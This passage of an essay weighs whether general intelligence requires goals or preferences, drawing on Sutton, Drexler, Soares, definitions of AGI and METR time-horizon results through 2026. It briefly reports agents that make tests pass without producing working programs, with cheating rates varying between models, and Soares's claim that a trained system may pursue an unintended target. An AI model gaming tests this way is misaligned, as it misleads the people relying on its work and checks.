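In his interview with Patel in September 2025, Sutton endorsed John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that language models have a goal, to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this is not a goal because "It doesn't change the world". During training, the next word of a passage stays the same whatever the network predicts.

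Sutton also argued that without a goal there is no right or wrong answer. A chess player learns that a move was bad by losing. A model trained on text learns what a person would probably have written, but not whether writing it was a good idea. Patel thought this training could give a model a head start, and that the model could then improve by trial and error. Sutton disagreed. He accepted that starting from human knowledge is not bad in principle, but said that researchers who do so become attached to it, and that methods that learn from experience eventually overtake theirs.

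Patel then pointed out that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton conceded that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and is "in some way given that goal". But he thought mathematics was a special case. Its rules are known, so a system can work out where each step leads, whereas it has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world.

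This concession weakens Sutton's argument about goals more than he allowed. Developers gave the model its goal by rewarding correct solutions, and they also reward code that passes its tests. If reward is enough for a goal in mathematics, it should be enough in programming. The difference he described is in how much the system knows about the world, not whether it has a goal. His point about prediction is sound for a base model, but it does not apply to an agent that has also been trained with rewards and whose tokens are commands that software carries out.

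Sutton also does not require a goal to be the system's own, so an assigned goal counts. He told Patel, "The reward function is arbitrary." A chess player's reward could be for winning and a squirrel's for getting nuts, and he would add a reward for understanding the environment better. His view therefore gives little support to critics who think a general intelligence must choose its own aims.

### Learning on the job

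Sutton's second complaint, which became more prominent in 2026, is that language models stop learning once people start using them. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left the programmer John Carmack's company in July to build an AI that learns in real time. He told Sequoia Capital that having a goal is a central part of the mind, but spent much more of the interview on the fact that a deployed model's weights never change. He put language models at about a quarter of intelligence. In a December talk at Tsinghua University, described in *图灵奖得主萨顿清华开炮* (黄, 2026), he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting one's behaviour, and called language models "learned machines" rather than learning machines.

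That definition requires both a goal and learning, and a system can have one without the other. For example, a chess program with fixed weights still plays to win but doesn't learn from its losses, while a weather model that updates itself after every storm keeps learning but has no goal in Sutton's sense.

He treats the two together because, in reinforcement learning, the goal supplies the standard for learning. The method he helped to invent, temporal difference learning, lets a system learn from a distant goal before reaching it. The system keeps an estimate *V* of how well things are going. When the next situation has the estimate *V*′, and there is no reward yet, the system updates the earlier one:

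*V* ← *V* + α(*V*′ − *V*)

Here α controls how fast it learns. Suppose a chess player puts her chance of winning at 50 per cent, then at 70 per cent after capturing a piece. With α = 0.1, her estimate for the earlier position rises to 52 per cent, and the improvement also reinforces the move that led to the capture. Sutton told Patel that someone building a company over ten years learns from signs of progress in the same way.

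Sutton thinks learning must continue because the world is so much larger than any mind, an idea he calls the big world hypothesis. No training could include the habits of one employer and her clients, which a new employee becomes useful by picking up. Today's models can keep notes in their prompts, but Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, think a system also needs to form new concepts by changing its weights. The obvious method is to update the whole network on each new example, but this damages what the network has already learned. Sutton calls this "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning speed, so that most barely change, and keep adding new units with random weights. Javed accepts that the coding tool Cursor already updates one of its models from its users' data, though only in large batches.

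A model's ability to learn on the job does not depend on whether it has preferences. A model could pass every test of preference and still retain nothing from the experiment after the conversation ended. Failure to learn on the job is therefore not evidence that models lack preferences.

Both of Sutton's concerns appear in his remarks about babies. In July he told reporters that a baby works on a small problem until it stops learning from it, then gets bored and moves on to another (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). He thinks no AI system does this, but that developers could get the same effect by letting an agent measure its own learning and treat progress as a reward. His account resembles the 2022 prize essayist's point about boredom and fits the finding by Molinaro and colleagues that most models kept brewing the same potion. However, the essayist thought programmers would first have to understand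 consciousness and free will, while Sutton describes a number that a program could calculate.

### Drexler on where wants come from

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler argues that people expect intelligent machines to want things because every intelligence they have met evolved. Genes survive only through animals that live long enough to reproduce, so intelligence developed in creatures whose abilities all served that end. Training instead adjusts a system's weights to improve its performance on tasks, and developers keep the designs and data that produce useful systems. A system never improves its score by keeping itself in existence. Even a poor intermediate version contributes to later ones, because the next adjustment starts from it, whereas an animal that dies before reproducing passes on no genes.

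Drexler claims that AI systems show "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a task. He acknowledges that they learn from the writing of people who value survival and power, and can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them. He also accepts that developers could build a machine with lasting aims.

Drexler describes how AI systems could do very large projects. Some models would draft plans, people would choose between them, other models would carry out the plan with a limited budget and authority, and others would check the results. Each model could be far better than any person at its part without caring about the project. Drexler thinks this would make it pointless, or worse, to build "an AGI", meaning one unified, autonomous agent. If he is right, machines could take over most intellectual work without developing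 the wants that critics are waiting for.

Drexler also has the easier claim to prove. He points out that people who expect all capable AI to become dangerously autonomous must show that this holds for every design, while he needs only one design that avoids it. Step 1 is also a universal claim, so a single generally intelligent system without preferences would refute it.

Drexler's argument works better for survival drives than for milder preferences. Training a model to please people could give it tastes as a by-product, and something like this may explain why the models Wang and colleagues tested favoured some questions over others. Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, but people bred dogs to be useful and dogs still have plenty of preferences. Dogs inherited many of these from wolves, though, and a language model has no such ancestor, except indirectly through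 the people whose writing it learned from.

### Soares on long tasks

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023) in reply to people who thought language models had turned out not to want much. He pointed out that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects, and argued that not wanting much and being bad at long tasks were the same fact. By wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense", he means bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside the system. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

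He starts from the fact that long projects run into more surprises than a plan written in advance can cover. If a project has twenty stages and each can turn out in three ways, a complete plan needs about 3.5 billion branches. To reach its target, the system therefore has to find a new route back towards it whenever something goes wrong, and from the outside this looks like wanting to reach the target.

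Soares adds that the target may not be the one the developers intended. Evolution favoured people who had many descendants, but it gave them a taste for good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control once they could.

Some readers objected that being good at pursuing goals is different from having them. A model that can work out how to get more of X can usually do the same for Y. If what it seems to want changes with every request, the want comes from the request, and people can control it by asking for something else. Soares's defenders replied that a system that wants whatever it is told to want still wants something. They are right by his definition, but it counts assigned goals as wants.

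Another objection is that a system could complete a long task without having a long-term goal. A company could train a system for a six-month project by having people rate each hour of its work. The system might then aim only at the next good rating, while the raters kept the project's final goal in mind. The reader who raised this objection thought that companies often reach long-term goals in a similar way. A defender of Soares answered that a company's employees do want something, namely to satisfy their bosses. That may be so, but an employee can satisfy her boss every day for six months without caring whether the project gets finished.

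Chess programs are also a problem for the argument. They plan many moves ahead but do nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board. If this still counts as wanting to win, then even very limited systems can want things. Otherwise, a system can plan well without wanting anything.

Soares gives the best reason for accepting step 1, but it is of little use to a critic who also accepts step 2, that present systems do not convincingly show preferences. The critic has to use "wanting" in the same sense in both steps. If wanting means steering around obstacles towards a target, it grows with ability, and any agent that can finish a long task already does it to some extent. If it means something more, such as having a goal that nobody assigned, Soares has not shown that general intelligence needs it.

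### What definitions of AGI require

Some of the disagreement is about words. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and in 2007 proposed measuring it by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They gave each agent π a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each environment is weighted by 2^(−*K*(μ)), so simpler environments count for more. If an agent expects a reward of 0.8 in an environment with a three-bit description and 0.4 in one with a four-bit description, those two environments add 0.8/8 + 0.4/16 = 0.125 to its score.

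In this definition, the environment supplies the reward, and the agent does not choose what earns it. An agent with strong preferences of its own would score lower whenever they led it away from the reward. Like Sutton's definition, this one requires agents to pursue goals, but it penalizes some of the independence that other critics demand. Drexler thinks definitions of this kind are too narrow, because writing an insightful answer to a question is surely intelligent. Legg and Hutter could reply that giving a good answer is a goal like any other.

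*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. None of the ten requires the system to want anything, so the definition leaves out Sutton's first complaint. It includes his second, because storing long-term memories is close to what he means by learning on the job. GPT-5 scored about 57 per cent overall but zero on that ability.

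OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" need not mean having goals of one's own, since an accountant can work autonomously on accounts that somebody else needs. Beckstead's test is whether a program can do any human job cheaply enough, and it does not mention autonomy.

The prize essayist and Jaeger define general intelligence to include choosing one's own goals or problems. They are free to do so, and it makes step 1 true by definition. But "AGI is not near" could then be true even if machines did every office job in the world next year, so it wouldn't answer the question most people have when they ask about AGI.

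### The record at the end of 2026

The three positions lead to different expectations about what AI systems can do without goals of their own. The following recent results bear on these expectations.

| Result | Source of the goal | Sutton on goals | Drexler | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of famous open problems | The statement to be proved | Little effect; he had exempted mathematics | Helps | Little effect |
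| Software tasks that take a person a week | The task description | Hurts | Helps | Helps his first claim, not his second |
| Weaker work where success is hard to check | The task description | Helps | Little effect | Little effect |
| Personal agents that act unprompted | The user, in broad terms | Hurts slightly | Hurts his claim about defaults | Helps slightly |

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis the following month. These results are consistent with Sutton's claim that intelligence needs a goal, since a conjecture provides one. They are harder to reconcile with his claim that text prediction is the wrong place to start, because models that started there have now solved problems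 that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. They are close to ideal examples for Drexler, since a proof is equally good whether or not its author cares about the problem. They test Soares's argument only weakly, because although a search for a proof meets many dead ends, the rules of logic stay the same throughout.

For software, the best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take, then has an agent attempt the task six times. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is one half. For GPT-5 this was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always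 succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of passing 40 hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR had already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours by March, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR added longer tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

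METR stresses that its time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents are usually several times faster than people, so a horizon of a week does not mean that an agent works alone for a week. But METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a long task. An agent that finishes a task like the repair has kept returning to its target in the way Soares described.

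His second claim, that the target may differ from the intended one, has less support. METR writes its tasks so that the goal is clear and software can check the result. Some agents pursue a passing test instead of a working program, but Gray Swan's cheating rates vary widely between recent models, and GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever cheated. A model's skill at long tasks evidently does not determine how often it cheats.

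Models do less well when nobody can easily check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. These results are reasons to think AGI has not arrived, by Beckstead's test or OpenAI's definition.

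Sutton's explanation is that developers cannot reward good judgement if they cannot recognise it automatically, so training gives the model no goal to learn from. Lack of context may explain just as much. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer, whereas an experienced employee knows a great deal about her organisation that no prompt mentions. Researchers could test this by giving a model and a newly hired expert the same work and the same written background. If both fell short of the experienced staff by a similar amount, the problem would be missing experience rather than missing goals.

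Personal agents are the most recent development. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI had opened its agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things without a separate instruction each time. By late October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

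These products make Boudry's picture of programs that sit idle until someone asks them a question look dated. They still take initiative only for purposes the user has given them, as a good secretary books the train without being asked but doesn't choose the destination. They are a problem for Drexler mainly because people buy them. A later reviewer of Soares's post observed that language models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals by themselves, which reassures people who worry about AI and frustrates investors. Companies now have a strong reason to build models that do.

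### Animals that have preferences

Clear preferences in a machine would be poor evidence of general intelligence, because so many creatures without general intelligence have them. Suppose someone gives a system a 10 per cent chance of being generally intelligent, and believes that every general intelligence shows preferences. Finding preferences in the system should raise that estimate to 18 per cent if half of all systems without general intelligence also show them, but only to 11 per cent if nine in ten do. The second figure may be more realistic, since rats, crabs and perhaps even nematode worms show preferences without being generally intelligent.

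Sutton would object to treating animals as a low standard. Patel told him that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, and that we need to understand what makes humans able to. Sutton disagreed, saying that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, since language is only "a small veneer". In the Sequoia interview, he praised squirrels for always getting into the bird feeder, whatever obstacles its owner puts in the way. This persistence is very nearly what Soares means by wanting, but Sutton is impressed by how the squirrel learns to climb, jump and plan, far more than by its liking for seeds.

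Animals show that preferences can exist without much intellectual ability. Today's AI systems have roughly the opposite profile. They prove theorems and write software, but there is little evidence that anything motivates them. Sutton and Patel both connected this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and the reverse. The record of AI systems so far suggests that a great deal of intellectual ability can exist with little sign of preferences, but it has not shown that all of it can.

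### From preferences to dates

Sutton's forecasts are a good reason not to conclude that AGI is far off because language models lack goals. He thinks these models have no goals outside special cases such as mathematics. Yet in July he said that AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years, as 胡 (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, and in December he told an audience at Tsinghua that 15 years could be enough. He expects AGI to come from a different design, and the slow part of building that design is getting it to learn continually and form its own abstractions. Giving it a goal is easy by comparison, because a programmer can choose any reward.

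Developers have worked hard to get models to pursue assigned goals, and progress has been fast. They have little reason to want an assistant with unassigned goals, and they train models to stay within their instructions. If models lack such goals, lack of demand explains it at least as well as difficulty does. A lack of preferences would suggest that general intelligence is still far off if developers had spent years trying to create them and failed, but that has not happened.

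People also make the opposite inference, from growing abilities to an early date. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold each year and took this as a sign that AGI might be about three years away, although it also predicted that growth would soon slow. A working year is about fifty working weeks, so going from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 20 months, and horizons would reach a working year in the middle of 2028. If the doubling time went back to METR's earlier estimate of seven months, they would reach it in early 2030.

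Errors in the horizons matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But that would move the date by only about four months, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The larger uncertainty is what a model could do by that date. A model with a one-year horizon could succeed about half the time at year-long software projects with clear goals and automatic checks. METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

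AI could also speed up its own development. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. However, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Drexler points out that this kind of progress needs only tools that help build better tools, not a machine that wants to improve itself. Even the fastest route to AGI might therefore involve systems with no preferences about the outcome.

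If researchers found a model with a clear preference that it kept in every role, this would matter for ethics and safety, but the comparison with animals suggests that it should hardly change anyone's forecast. Soares connects wanting with skill at long tasks, but if the preference made the model better at them, its time horizon would already include the improvement, and counting the preference as well would count the same evidence twice.
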